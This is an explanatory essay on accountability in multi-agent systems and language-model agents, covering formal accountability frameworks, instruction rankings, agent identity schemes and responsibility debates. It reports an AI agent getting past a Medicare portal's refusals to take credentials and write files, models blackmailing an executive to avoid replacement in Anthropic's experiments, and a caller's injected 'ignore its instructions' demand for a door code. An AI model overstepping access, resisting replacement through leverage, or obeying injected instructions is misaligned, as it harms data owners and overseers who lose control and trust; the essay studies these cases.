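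The result is ⊤ ("true") if the events complete the plan and 0 ("false") if an event makes the plan impossible. Every event has an opposite that represents its definite failure, such as a deadline passing with no floors in place. The result is also 0 if the builder puts up the walls before the floors, because each event can happen only once and the walls can no longer come after the floors.

| What has happened | What remains of the plan | What fm can ask for |
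|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | site prepared · floors laid · walls built | Nothing, since r does not hold |
| The site is ready | floors laid · walls built | A progress report |
| The floors are down | walls built | A progress report |
| The walls are up | ⊤ | Proof of the finished work |
| The site is ready, but the floors have become impossible | 0 | An explanation of the failure |

If the floors become impossible to build, the builder has to disclose the event that made them impossible. But if nobody can prepare the site, r can never hold and the builder's accountability lapses. In that case, fm has to question the agent that was preparing the site, which is fair to the builder and more likely to reveal the cause.

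### Whether anyone has accepted the work

A designer can write down any number of accountabilities, but they are of little use if the agents concerned never accepted the work. Accountability fitting is a test for this. For every A(x, y, r, u), the same agent x must have made a declaration R(x, q) that covers whatever remains of u after r. In symbols, the test is:

(u / r) / q̂ = ⊤

Here q̂ is any sequence of events that completes q. The agent needs only one such sequence, even if several exist.

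Suppose the builder has declared R(bl, floors laid · walls built). Once the site is ready, the floors and walls remain to be done. Laying the floors and then building the walls leaves nothing to do, so the test succeeds. Without that declaration, the test fails. It also fails if the builder has accepted only the floors, because the walls remain. If the builder has accepted only the walls, the result is 0, because building walls without floors breaks the required order.

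The designer can run this test before any work starts. When an agent applies for a role, the organisation checks whether the agent conforms to that role's part of the fitting. If either paint or wallpaper would do, the designer can write a separate set of accountabilities for each, and the declarations have to support only one set.

Baroglio reported that if the fitting holds, there is at least one sequence of events in which the agents carry out everything they declared and satisfy all the accountabilities in one of the acceptable sets. A designer can therefore check the plan for a house and find that no agent is responsible for building the walls. But the check takes every declaration at face value, so it would still pass a builder who has no bricks.

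### Control through other agents

The manager fm has declared that it accepts responsibility for the frame, although other agents do all the physical work. This declaration satisfies the fitting test. A separate test breaks the job into pieces to check whether fm has control.

An agent needs control of both things if both must happen, but of only one if either is enough. For a sequence, it needs control of the first step and, once that step is done, of the rest. An agent can also have control through another agent. For example, fm controls the laying of the floors if the builder is accountable to fm for them and fm can bring about the condition for that accountability, which is a prepared site. The agent preparing the site, spc, is also accountable to fm.

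The calculation eventually reaches single steps such as "floors laid", which it can't break down further. For these, it relies on the responsibility declarations of the agents that do the work.

Baroglio's lecture includes a faulty version of the house that shows why the group needs both tests. In it, spc answers to bo, the agent in charge of the whole project, instead of to fm, and nobody is accountable for the plumbing. By the published definitions, the fitting test would still succeed, because it checks only the accountabilities that exist, and an agent has made a suitable declaration for each. The control test fails because fm has accepted the whole frame but has no right to ask about the site.

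The designer could fix this by making spc answer to fm and the plumber answer to the manager of the interior and exterior work. Another design in the lecture removes the middle managers and has every worker answer to bo directly. Both designs are valid. In the first, a problem with the floors goes to the frame manager, which deals only with the frame, while in the second, bo hears about it sooner but also hears about every other problem in the house.

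The test checks for something weaker than control, which Baroglio defined as the capability of bringing events about, possibly through other agents. However, fm only has the right to ask the builder for an account, and a manager who can only ask why the floors are late can't get them finished. Apple's directly responsible individual has the same problem if other departments can ignore her. In the triangle model, the right to ask would strengthen fm's identity-event link somewhat, since fm could learn of a problem in time to hire another builder. It would strengthen the link much less if fm had no money to hire one.

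### A help desk that reports its failures

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues tried out these ideas on incident management, a standard example of a business process in which a company deals with a customer's problem. In *Accountability and Agents for Engineering Business Processes*, they rebuilt the process in JaCaMo. The customer reports the problem to an account manager, who either solves it or asks first-level support for help. First-level support can turn to second-level support, which can turn to a software developer. In the original process, each of them sends a message and waits for a reply, so if one never answers, the others may wait indefinitely.

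The published part of the design gives the account manager five accountabilities. It answers to the customer for asking for a description of the problem and, once the description arrives, for explaining a solution. It answers to the company for the same two steps and for following procedure, which means asking first-level support about any problem it can't handle. The customer has no say in that last step because they are not an employee. Three declarations by the account manager are enough to support all five.

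The programmer turns each matching pair of declaration and accountability into a group of plans. Some of these plans do the work. If the account manager can handle the problem, it sends the customer the solution, and otherwise it starts the procedure for first-level support and waits for feedback. Other plans deal with failures, either the account manager's own or one that first-level support reports:

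- If the account manager tried to solve the problem itself and failed, it sends the customer an error message.
- If it is still waiting for first-level support, it asks the customer to call again.
- If first-level support reports a failure, the account manager also asks the customer to call again, and it drops what it was doing.

When the work succeeds, the agent usually sends no separate account. Baldoni and colleagues followed Garfinkel in treating visible, completed work as its own proof. They would require an explicit account if the account-taker couldn't see the work or if somebody had to certify how the agent did it.

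The new version prevents endless waiting by adding one-day limits to its process diagram, after which each level of support has to explain its failure to the level that asked. But "please call again" is a poor explanation, because it doesn't tell the customer whether the developer was busy or the request was lost, and the problem remains unsolved. Whatever detail first-level support reports, the account manager's plan sends the customer the same message. Baldoni and colleagues left the content of accounts to each system's designer because it depends so much on the subject. That is reasonable, but it means the method doesn't cover the hardest part of a helpful answer.

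The help desk was an illustration, presented with code for the account manager but no measurements of how the system performed. A good test would put the same faults into the old and new versions and count how many customers got their problems solved. Counting replies would favour the new version even if it only asked customers to call again.

### Accounts that lead to repairs

Later versions give more detail on what should happen after an agent reports a failure. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) divided accountability into two parts. One is an agreement that y may ask and x must answer. The other is a structure that lets x answer, either because x is responsible for the work or because the responsible agents must report to x. This structure is a tree whose branches each end with an agent that has accepted responsibility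 for a step.

The clearest example is the bakery in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022). Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes the bread, and Sheila sells it. A customer who has placed an order can ask Harold, the owner, about any part of the process. Harold did none of the work, but he can get an account of the baking from Bart and pass it on.

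Accounts can be useful even when nothing has gone wrong. Sheila prices the bread by the type of flour, which only Mike knows. Once the owner has authorised her to ask, she asks Bart, who asks Mike if he doesn't know himself. She can ask again about the next batch, because an accountability in this version stays open after the agent has answered. The group also changed how accountabilities respond to events. The condition r still shrinks as events occur, but u stays whole, because y may want to know about completed steps.

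To handle failures, the designer adds a recovery to the plan as an alternative. The 2021 paper gives the example of a yoghurt production line that can run out of stock when it is time to put on the lids. The plan becomes "produce the yoghurt, or order the missing product". A choice succeeds if either option does, so a shortage no longer reduces the whole plan to 0. A supervisor that has accepted responsibility for placing the order learns of the shortage through the accountabilities.

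The group calls this robustness, meaning that the system can reach an acceptable end despite a particular disturbance. That end is not always the one everybody wanted. For example, ordering more lids completes the revised plan but leaves an open pot of yoghurt on the line, and a designer who wants that pot sealed has to add more steps.

*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to a factory cell with five machines, including a conveyor belt, a press and a two-armed robot. If the supplier reports a delay, the robot queries the belt for the number of metal plates left. If there are ten or fewer, the organisation instructs the robot to slow production. The robot's program sets the speed to 70% if at least five plates remain and to 30% if two to four remain, and it stops production if one or none remains.

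In two other examples, the robot asks a lifting table which of its motors has failed so that staff can repair it, and asks the press why it has slowed down. If the press reports that a person has come too close, the robot triggers an emergency stop. In each case, one machine detects the problem and another deals with it. Knowing which motor broke saves the repair crew some time, whereas punishing the table would achieve nothing.

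Baldoni and colleagues claimed that accountability adds no significant computing overhead to an ordinary JaCaMo organisation. This is plausible for a cell with five machines, since the extra work is mostly a few more goals and messages, but they gave no timings. An organisation with thousands of agents and long chains of reports would be a harder test.

The factory paper also separates accountability from blame. An account-giver is not necessarily at fault, because it may be reporting on another agent's work. The paper warns that sanctions can end accountability, because an agent that has been punished no longer has to explain what it did. In Schlenker's model, by contrast, audiences judge people against standards and then reward or punish them. The customer who hears "please call again" gets something close to an excuse, since the account manager was waiting for support and so lacked control.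 Luca's manager would use such an excuse to decide how far to hold him responsible, whereas the account-taker in the Turin systems uses it mainly to decide what to do next.

### When the account is false or never comes

All of this depends on agents declaring truthfully and reporting accurately, which the formal tests don't check. In the help-desk paper, Baldoni and colleagues suggested that a later version might check whether an agent has all the necessary plans when it takes on a role. That would catch a plumber with no plan for air conditioning, but not one whose plan doesn't work. The agent's owner would also have to let somebody inspect its code.

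The group calls an account "sound" if the agent giving it has access to the relevant information, directly or through others. This meaning is narrower than readers might expect, because an agent with perfect access can still report something false. Suppose the belt has one plate left but reports eight because of a faulty count. The robot will run at 70% and then stop abruptly when the plates run out, the expensive outcome the request was supposed to prevent. The tree of accountabilities would help engineers trace the error to the belt only after the robot had stopped.

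Reports of success have the same weakness. In JaCaMo, an agent tells the organisation that it has achieved a goal, and the organisation moves on to the next step. The account manager's sample program sends the customer a solution and marks the goal as achieved without checking that the solution worked. Luca's manager could compare his story with the electronic record of the lock. A designer could similarly take the plate count from a separate sensor, or let the customer decide when the problem is solved.

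An agent might also refuse to answer. The group argued against relying on obligations because an agent may be unable to fulfil one or may prefer the penalty. Providing an account is also an obligation, so the same objection applies. It is weaker here, because explaining a failure is usually easier than doing the job, and the agent accepted this duty when it joined. But an agent that gains from hiding a mistake, or has crashed, will not explain anything. The organisation can at least tell from a missed deadline that something is wrong, even if nobody learns the cause.

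The 2021 design also limits the right to ask for an account. A request fails if r doesn't hold or if asking is not one of the agent's own duties. This protects agents from constant questioning, but it also prevents an agent from asking about a well-founded suspicion unless the designer anticipated the situation. For example, if fm hears that the builder has gone bankrupt, it still can't demand an account until the site is ready.

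The most serious limit is that the designer must foresee disturbances. The group wants organisations to cope with unforeseen conditions, but its proofs cover only disturbances for which the designer has provided a recovery. In an early version, the designer listed the exceptional events that mattered and linked each to the steps it would prevent. If the designer listed flooding as an event that prevents work on the floors, the organisation automatically requests an account when the site floods. Otherwise, fm may still learn that the floors are late, but the organisation will have no recovery ready.

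Recoveries can also fail. The supplier of yoghurt lids may be out of stock, and so may the next supplier. Baldoni and colleagues accepted that each recovery could need its own backup, and that in practice the designer has to stop adding them at some point. After that, the right agent may receive an accurate account and have no plan for what to do.

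## The three links in agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can improvise, whereas the agents in the Turin systems can carry out only the plans that programmers wrote for them. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and letting it choose each step. If Giacomo asked such an agent for air conditioning halfway through building a house, it would probably try something, whether or not it could do the job well.

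Schlenker and his co-authors were explaining how people judge other people. No published study seems to have measured their three links for agents built on language models, so the evidence for the model may not carry over when the links are matched to instructions, permissions and logs. Applying the model this way concerns whom people would hold responsible and why, and leaves open whether the agent itself can owe anybody a duty.

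### Where an agent's rules come from

Luca gets his rules from one manager, but an agent built on a language model gets them from the company that trained the model, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it, and their rules may conflict. Suppose the manager puts such an agent on the intercom and tells it never to give out the door code. A caller types that he lives on the third floor and tells the agent to ignore its instructions and give him the code.

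OpenAI covers cases like this in its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. The editions from late 2025 rank OpenAI's root rules first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by the instructions of the deploying business (which OpenAI calls the developer), the user's instructions, and default guidelines that a business or a user can change. The intercom agent should therefore not reveal the code. Text that an agent finds in a web page or a file has no authority unless someone with authority grants it.

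Anthropic ranks the same three parties less rigidly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should generally give the most trust to Anthropic, then to the deploying business, then to the user, but a business can't remove certain protections for users. For example, Claude should still direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk. If a caller reports smoke on the stairs, Claude should do this even if the manager has told it to discuss only deliveries.

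A ranking like this strengthens the event-prescription link because it turns competing instructions into a set an agent can use. It also determines which instructions count as rules. Both companies want their agents to treat a stranger's instruction as information about what the stranger wants.

But a ranking can't resolve a conflict between rules on the same level. If the manager gave the agent Luca's two conflicting door rules, it would still have no way to choose between them when a stranger without papers arrived. Models may also fail to follow a published ranking. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models simple conflicting instructions about the format of an answer and found that the models often failed to prioritize the higher-ranking instruction. Newer models may do better, but a published rule is still weak evidence of what an agent will do.

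The companies also use these documents in training, and house rules have no comparable use. The developer writes the rule and then shapes the agent it applies to. The prescription and identity corners of the triangle are therefore less separate than they are for Luca, who already had a character when he took the job.

### What a role binds

It is harder to identify what the manager has hired when she puts an agent on the intercom than when she hires a man as doorman. The table lists four candidates for the identity corner of the triangle.

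| Candidate | Why a role might bind it | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training has shaped how it responds to rules | It fills thousands of different roles at once |
| One running copy | It has the instructions for this job | It may no longer exist when somebody asks what happened |
| The deployed product | It has a stable name, purpose and set of permissions | It may contain several models, and an update can change them |
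| The company | It can sign a contract, pay damages and answer questions | It may not know what the agent did |

The deployed product most closely matches a doorman, since residents would say that "the intercom" should have answered. The company most closely matches whoever has to explain why it didn't. Among people, the one who should have acted and the one who has to explain are often the same person, and applying the triangle model has never required separating the two roles.

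In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use a story set in 2030 to illustrate how difficult it could become to count AI agents. A user lets an agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

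Arbel and his co-authors separate two tasks in such a case. Thin identification ties each action to a human principal, so that the FBI knows whom to question. Thick identification distinguishes the agents from one another as lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identification because owners will not be able to watch or control everything their agents do. The law will sometimes have to penalise an agent directly, and penalising the wrong agent will not deter the one that did the harm. They present this as a practical argument that doesn't depend on whether agents are conscious.

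Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A secure digital certificate would mark each of its official actions, and the AI manager that held the certificate could pass limited permissions to other agents. This would make it easy to trace an action to the human owners. For thick identification, the proposal relies on incentives. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and they expect badly run A-corps to run out of resources eventually.

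An A-corp would make a good identity corner, because it would have lasting roles and something to lose. The incentive argument is less convincing for a copy that exists for twenty minutes and has no use for next year's budget. Competition also takes time to remove bad managers, and other people bear the harm in the meantime. An agent that acts without the certificate has not legally acted for the A-corp, so an agent might leave the certificate out when doing something its owners would have to pay for. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

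Engineers have mostly worked on the thin version. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that agents could bear liability themselves, since agents have no legal status and the law of agency attributes an agent's actions to its principal. In their example, an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The owner must first prove their identity to the buying agent with a biometric check, and a public blockchain records which agent belongs to whom. The buying agent then gives the merchant a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program and a credential stating what the owner has authorised.

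This would expose an impostor or a buyer who denied owning the agent, but it would not show whether the agent had understood the request. A registered program with valid permission can still buy the wrong laptop, and the owner may reasonably feel less responsible for that than for a purchase they approved themselves.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that tries to identify principals without exposing them to every shop and platform. One government agency knows who the person is, and another knows which agent belongs to a pseudonym. Neither agency alone can name an agent's owner, so an investigator with legal authority has to compel both. He, Shan and colleagues, whose organisations include the system's builders, admit that this protection is institutional. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. The paper predates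 the system's launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no measurements of the system in use.

They argue that legal accountability needs a reliable path from the action to the agent and from the agent to a definite legal principal. This path resembles the triangle but contains no rule. From a perfect trace, the laptop's merchant could learn whose agent had placed the order, but not whether the order broke any instruction. The principal may also be the wrong person to blame. He and colleagues note that a front man can be a definite legal person without being the one actually responsible. Identity schemes of this kind therefore help more with accountability than with the prescription-identity link, because they establish whom to ask but not what the agent's role required.

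### What an agent can do and what its records show

In the Turin examples, the usual worry about control was that an agent lacked the means to do its job. Agents built on language models have this problem too, but a model that is good at finding ways around obstacles may also be able to do things that nobody gave it permission to do.

In the triangle model, permission belongs with the prescriptions because it concerns what the agent may do, while competence and access determine what it can do. A locked door that the agent can't open weakens the identity-event link. A sign that reads "staff only" states the rule but leaves the agent's control intact. A business that relies on the sign may have meant to limit that control, but it has strengthened one of the links to the prescriptions instead.

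Judges need records to establish how much control an agent had, though the records don't give it any control. He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified record tied to a particular agent. Suppose an agent connects to a database once and makes 200 requests, one of which opens a private file. One record per session would show only that the agent connected, while one per request would show which request opened the file. Finer records also let the service follow the same agent over time, which the agent's owner may not want. The Chinese system places the surface at the level of individual requests, but only for services that require accountability.

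When several agents share a job, even a complete log may not show which one caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent at fault and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then tried to identify both. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. Models identified the agent more accurately when shown the whole log at once, but were better at finding the decisive step when they went through the log one step at a time.

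A manager who penalised an agent based on such a verdict would be wrong nearly half the time. Later in 2025, *AgenTracer*, by Guibin Zhang and colleagues, described a small model trained for this task that beat much larger commercial models by up to 18%. These results are old for this field, and current models may do considerably better. The low score for steps matters more than the low score for agents, because an engineer needs to know what went wrong to fix the system.

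The benchmark's definition of fault is also narrower than the triangle's. Under the benchmark, the agent at fault is the one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but people blamed Ben more than Adam even though Adam seemed more necessary to Veronica's death. The benchmark also picks out a single decisive error, whereas under the triangle model two agents can both be highly responsible if one made a mistake and the other had the job of checking for it. An automatic judge could therefore score 100% on this test and still assign blame differently from the people its verdicts affect.

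### Stating a duty, acting on it and accepting it

Luca can recite the rule about the bell, open the door when it rings, and sign for the late shift, and he could do any one of these without the others. When an agent built on a language model recites a rule, that is almost worthless as evidence, because repeating an instruction is the easiest thing for such a model to do.

There is better evidence on whether agents act according to their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,000 conversations between pairs of agents, each with its own role and goal, such as a customer and a seller. Sometimes one agent dropped its role and began to mirror its partner. A customer's agent, for example, might start to speak for the seller. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of task. Reasoning models, which work through a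 problem before answering, still did it in about a third of conversations. The problem appeared mainly after seven or more turns, and better-worded instructions did not remove it. Requiring the agents to answer in a fixed structure reduced the rate to 9%.

This resembles a weak prescription-identity link. The instructions were clear and the agent could have followed them, but the connection between the instructions and this particular speaker faded. The comparison has limits, because a human buyer who started talking like the salesman would still know whose money he was spending.

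Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found much less trouble with roles. They sorted failures into fourteen kinds, and disobeying a role accounted for under 2% of them. The two studies are compatible, because Cemri and colleagues measured a share of all labelled failures rather than a share of conversations, and many of the systems they examined had agents working towards one shared goal, where mirroring a partner does less damage. Mismatches between reasoning and action, in which an agent worked out what it should do and then did something else, were far more common than disobeying a role, at about 13%.

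Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a more alarming gap between statement and action in *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments at Anthropic. They gave models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them, along with a secret they could use against him. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. Some models acknowledged in their reasoning that the act was unethical before going ahead, which shows that an agent can state a rule correctly and break it in the same run. The researchers designed the scene to leave the models few other options, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work.

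Neither kind of experiment tests acceptance. Under the ADOPT protocol, an agent could refuse a role without penalty, so its agreement was informative. A business usually gives a language-model agent its role in a paragraph of instructions, and the agent's "understood" may be just the most likely reply. A useful experiment would let agents decline a role without penalty, then compare those that accepted with agents given the same instructions and no choice. If the agents that accepted kept to the role more often, acceptance would help a manager predict whether an agent will keep to its role. The experiment would also have to rule out the possibility that they did better only because agents had declined the harder roles.

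### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI wanted its models to answer such questions from published statistics.

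Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based largely on documents the government released in November, places the breach at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs, refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent got past the refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

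The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records, and the portal was separate from the systems that handle claims. The government called the impact minor, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

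Asking which link was weak gives a different answer for each actor and event.

| Actor and event | Event-prescription link | Prescription-identity link | Identity-event link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | Fairly strong, since the portal refused access | Unclear, since it was a test model with no lasting role | Strong, since it took the steps itself |
| OpenAI runs an agent that opens the files | Strong, since it wanted published statistics only | Strong, since it ran the test | Mixed, since it set up the run but did not notice the breach |
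| OpenAI delays telling Australia | Weak in law | Strong | Strong once it knew |

The first row depends partly on the agent's instructions. If OpenAI had told it to use only published figures, it broke an explicit rule. If the designers intended this but didn't write it down, the refusals were the clearest rule the agent met, and a program trained to keep looking for answers may have treated them as obstacles. Either way, the agent's own triangle lacks the identity element, because the running copy had finished its task long before anyone asked about it, and the model had no job that anyone could dismiss it from.

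OpenAI had control before the run began, because it had chosen the task, the tools and the reduced safeguards. This weakens its most obvious excuse, that it neither intended the breach nor knew about it at the time, even if both claims are true. OpenAI did not rely heavily on that excuse. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the access "should not have happened".

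The delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also conceded that the response "was not good enough" and that even partial information would have been better sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No rule set a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

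OpenAI therefore answered for the agent, through Kwon and in a written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It gave this account by choice. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, and thin identification existed only in OpenAI's records. Finding it was expensive, and by October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a wider review of possible incidents, using models to help search about 50 petabytes of data.

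An identity scheme like the Chinese one might have let Services Australia find out whose agent had called, but only if the portal had required identification. A public statistics site has good reasons not to require it, since researchers who want to know what the country spends on skin cream shouldn't have to register first.

OpenAI's account also changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. Even so, such a change is a good reason for the party receiving an account to check it, and Services Australia did check its own logs against what OpenAI had told it.

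Services Australia was also slow to respond. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach in June. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible advice but awkward coming from the company whose agent had got in. Schlenker warned that an excuse works badly when it harms someone else.

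On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to set up a regulator and make reporting compulsory, with legislation to be introduced in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another idea from the review, an offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply to a company that is responsible for developing a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. This puts the company at the identity corner of the triangle. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's earlier control, but would not need to show that anyone there knew about a particular run.

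OpenAI will probably escape penalties for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, states that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that companies that report incidents in time can expect some protection from penalties under the new rules. This protection would be sensible, because the best evidence about a breach like this one is in the company's own logs, and a company that expects to be punished for what it finds there has less reason to look.

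## Whether an artificial agent can owe a duty

Many people would say that OpenAI's agent should have stayed out of the Medicare portal. The triangle model can help explain that judgement, but it can't show that it is right or that the agent had a duty to stay out.

A manager who blames Luca because of an out-of-date roster can find her mistake by checking who had agreed to work. If she instead blames the software that runs the door, she also has to show that software can owe a duty at all. The triangle model doesn't help her show this, because it is a theory about judging people, who can obviously have duties.

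Some duties depend on what people think. Luca has duties as a doorman because the owners and residents treat them as part of the job, and a company has legal duties because the law assigns them. A legislature could give software legal duties too. An artificial agent might therefore have assigned duties, which an organisation or a law attaches to its role, without having moral duties. Breaching a moral duty would be a wrong committed by the agent itself. Philosophers mostly argue about moral duties, but the software designs from Turin need only assigned ones.

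### How people divide the blame

People are willing to blame software, at least in experiments. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose the method. In a third, the AI decided on its own to seek money as a way to gain influence. Between 50 and 60 people read each version and rated the AI and the user separately, on scales from 0 to 100.

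| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the user ordered the crime, participants blamed the user more than the AI. But in the experiments with two men, participants blamed Ben more for attacking Veronica than they blamed Adam for telling him to. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under the user's control, whereas Ben could have refused. This explanation fits the identity-event link in Schlenker's model.

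The other ratings are harder to explain by control. An AI that chose its own goal got no more blame than one that chose only the method, and the user still got a blame rating of 49.4 when the AI chose the goal, although it is hard to see what the user had done wrong. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause, even where the AI had performed the same action in the original story. Carro and Lagnado describe their approach as descriptive rather than normative, which matters here because it would be odd to defend a rule that assigns an uninvolved user about half the maximum blame.

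Average ratings also hide a lot of disagreement. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants gave a company an average of 70 points for responsibility, its AI 49, and the patients in the story 43. But the most common rating for the AI was 0, followed by 50 and then 100, so some participants thought it could not be responsible at all while others thought it was fully responsible. Participants with more experience of AI tended to assign it less responsibility.

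Whether an artificial agent seems to get more or less blame also depends on whom it is compared with. Participants in *The Double Standard of Ownership* never assigned more blame to property that could act for itself than to its owner. The article also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. These findings are compatible, because a car can get more blame than a human driver would and still get no more than its owner.

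### The case for reserving responsibility to humans

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, blame much of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it can carry out a task without a prompt at each step. Kantian moral philosophers use the word for a rational being's capacity to act on principles that it has reflected on and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani say that no current AI system has this capacity, and that treating independence from supervision as moral autonomy is a category mistake.

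They also argue that a machine's "decision" always rests on human decisions. If an agent deletes a database, somebody gave it permission to delete things, somebody designed its training and somebody approved its use. Calling the deletion "autonomous behaviour" stops people from asking who made those decisions.

This is good advice for anyone writing an incident report, but it doesn't prove that machines can't have duties. Other people's choices, including those of his parents and teachers, also shaped Luca's decisions, and he is still responsible for the door. And if machine responsibility were strictly a category mistake, no future system could be responsible either, because improving a system can't correct a category mistake. The claim that no current system qualifies is more modest and more plausible.

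*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that current machines can't be morally responsible because reactions such as praise, anger and punishment can't affect them, mentally or physically. To be morally responsible, on this account, is to be a justified target for such reactions, which are pointless if they can't affect their target. The ability to suffer isn't enough for responsibility, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

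The chapter does not rule out that future machines could feel pain. Suppose a scientist replaced a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that did the same job. If the person could still feel pain at the end, being made of silicon would not rule out feeling. The objection therefore depends partly on facts about machines that could change. A robot's scream would still not be evidence of pain, because a designer can program a robot to scream.

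On a more permissive view, moral agency comes in degrees, and humans and machines can share responsibility. Adults bear more responsibility than children partly because they can foresee and control more. By the same reasoning, a machine that predicts an accident well before its user can might deserve the larger share. But foresight and speed strengthen only the identity-event link. A chess program has no obligation to anyone, although it can calculate further ahead than any human player. Defenders of shared responsibility still have to explain why the rules bind the machine.

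### Whether anyone is left to blame

If machines can't be responsible, there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes an influential version of this worry from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. As computer systems become more complex, people have less direct control over them, and it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the systems do. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

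The Cambridge chapter replies that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of the harm. A driver with epilepsy can't steer during a seizure, but he is responsible for injuring a cyclist if he knew the risk and chose to drive. His choice helped cause the injury, and he was able to weigh it up beforehand. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way, even if nobody can predict which building it will hit. A user who has never considered the dangers is also responsible, because considering them is part of the user's role.

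The triangle model can account for the epileptic driver because it includes control that an actor used to have. But the chapter concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, thinks many of these cases are just accidents. He assumes without argument that current AI systems are not moral agents, and compares them to trained animals. The trainer of a police dog has to train it properly, keep its behaviour reasonably controllable and warn its handlers of the risks. The handler has to protect bystanders. If the dog bites someone because the trainer or handler neglected these duties, whoever was negligent is responsible, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Designers have more control over a machine than trainers have over a dog, so Köhler would hold designers to stricter standards.

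Unpredictability can make the humans more blameworthy. Köhler calls it reckless to send an armed robot into battle when nobody can predict how it will carry out its task. But if the risk was low and everyone took proper care, he thinks nobody is responsible, and a responsibility gap is a problem only when somebody ought to be responsible.

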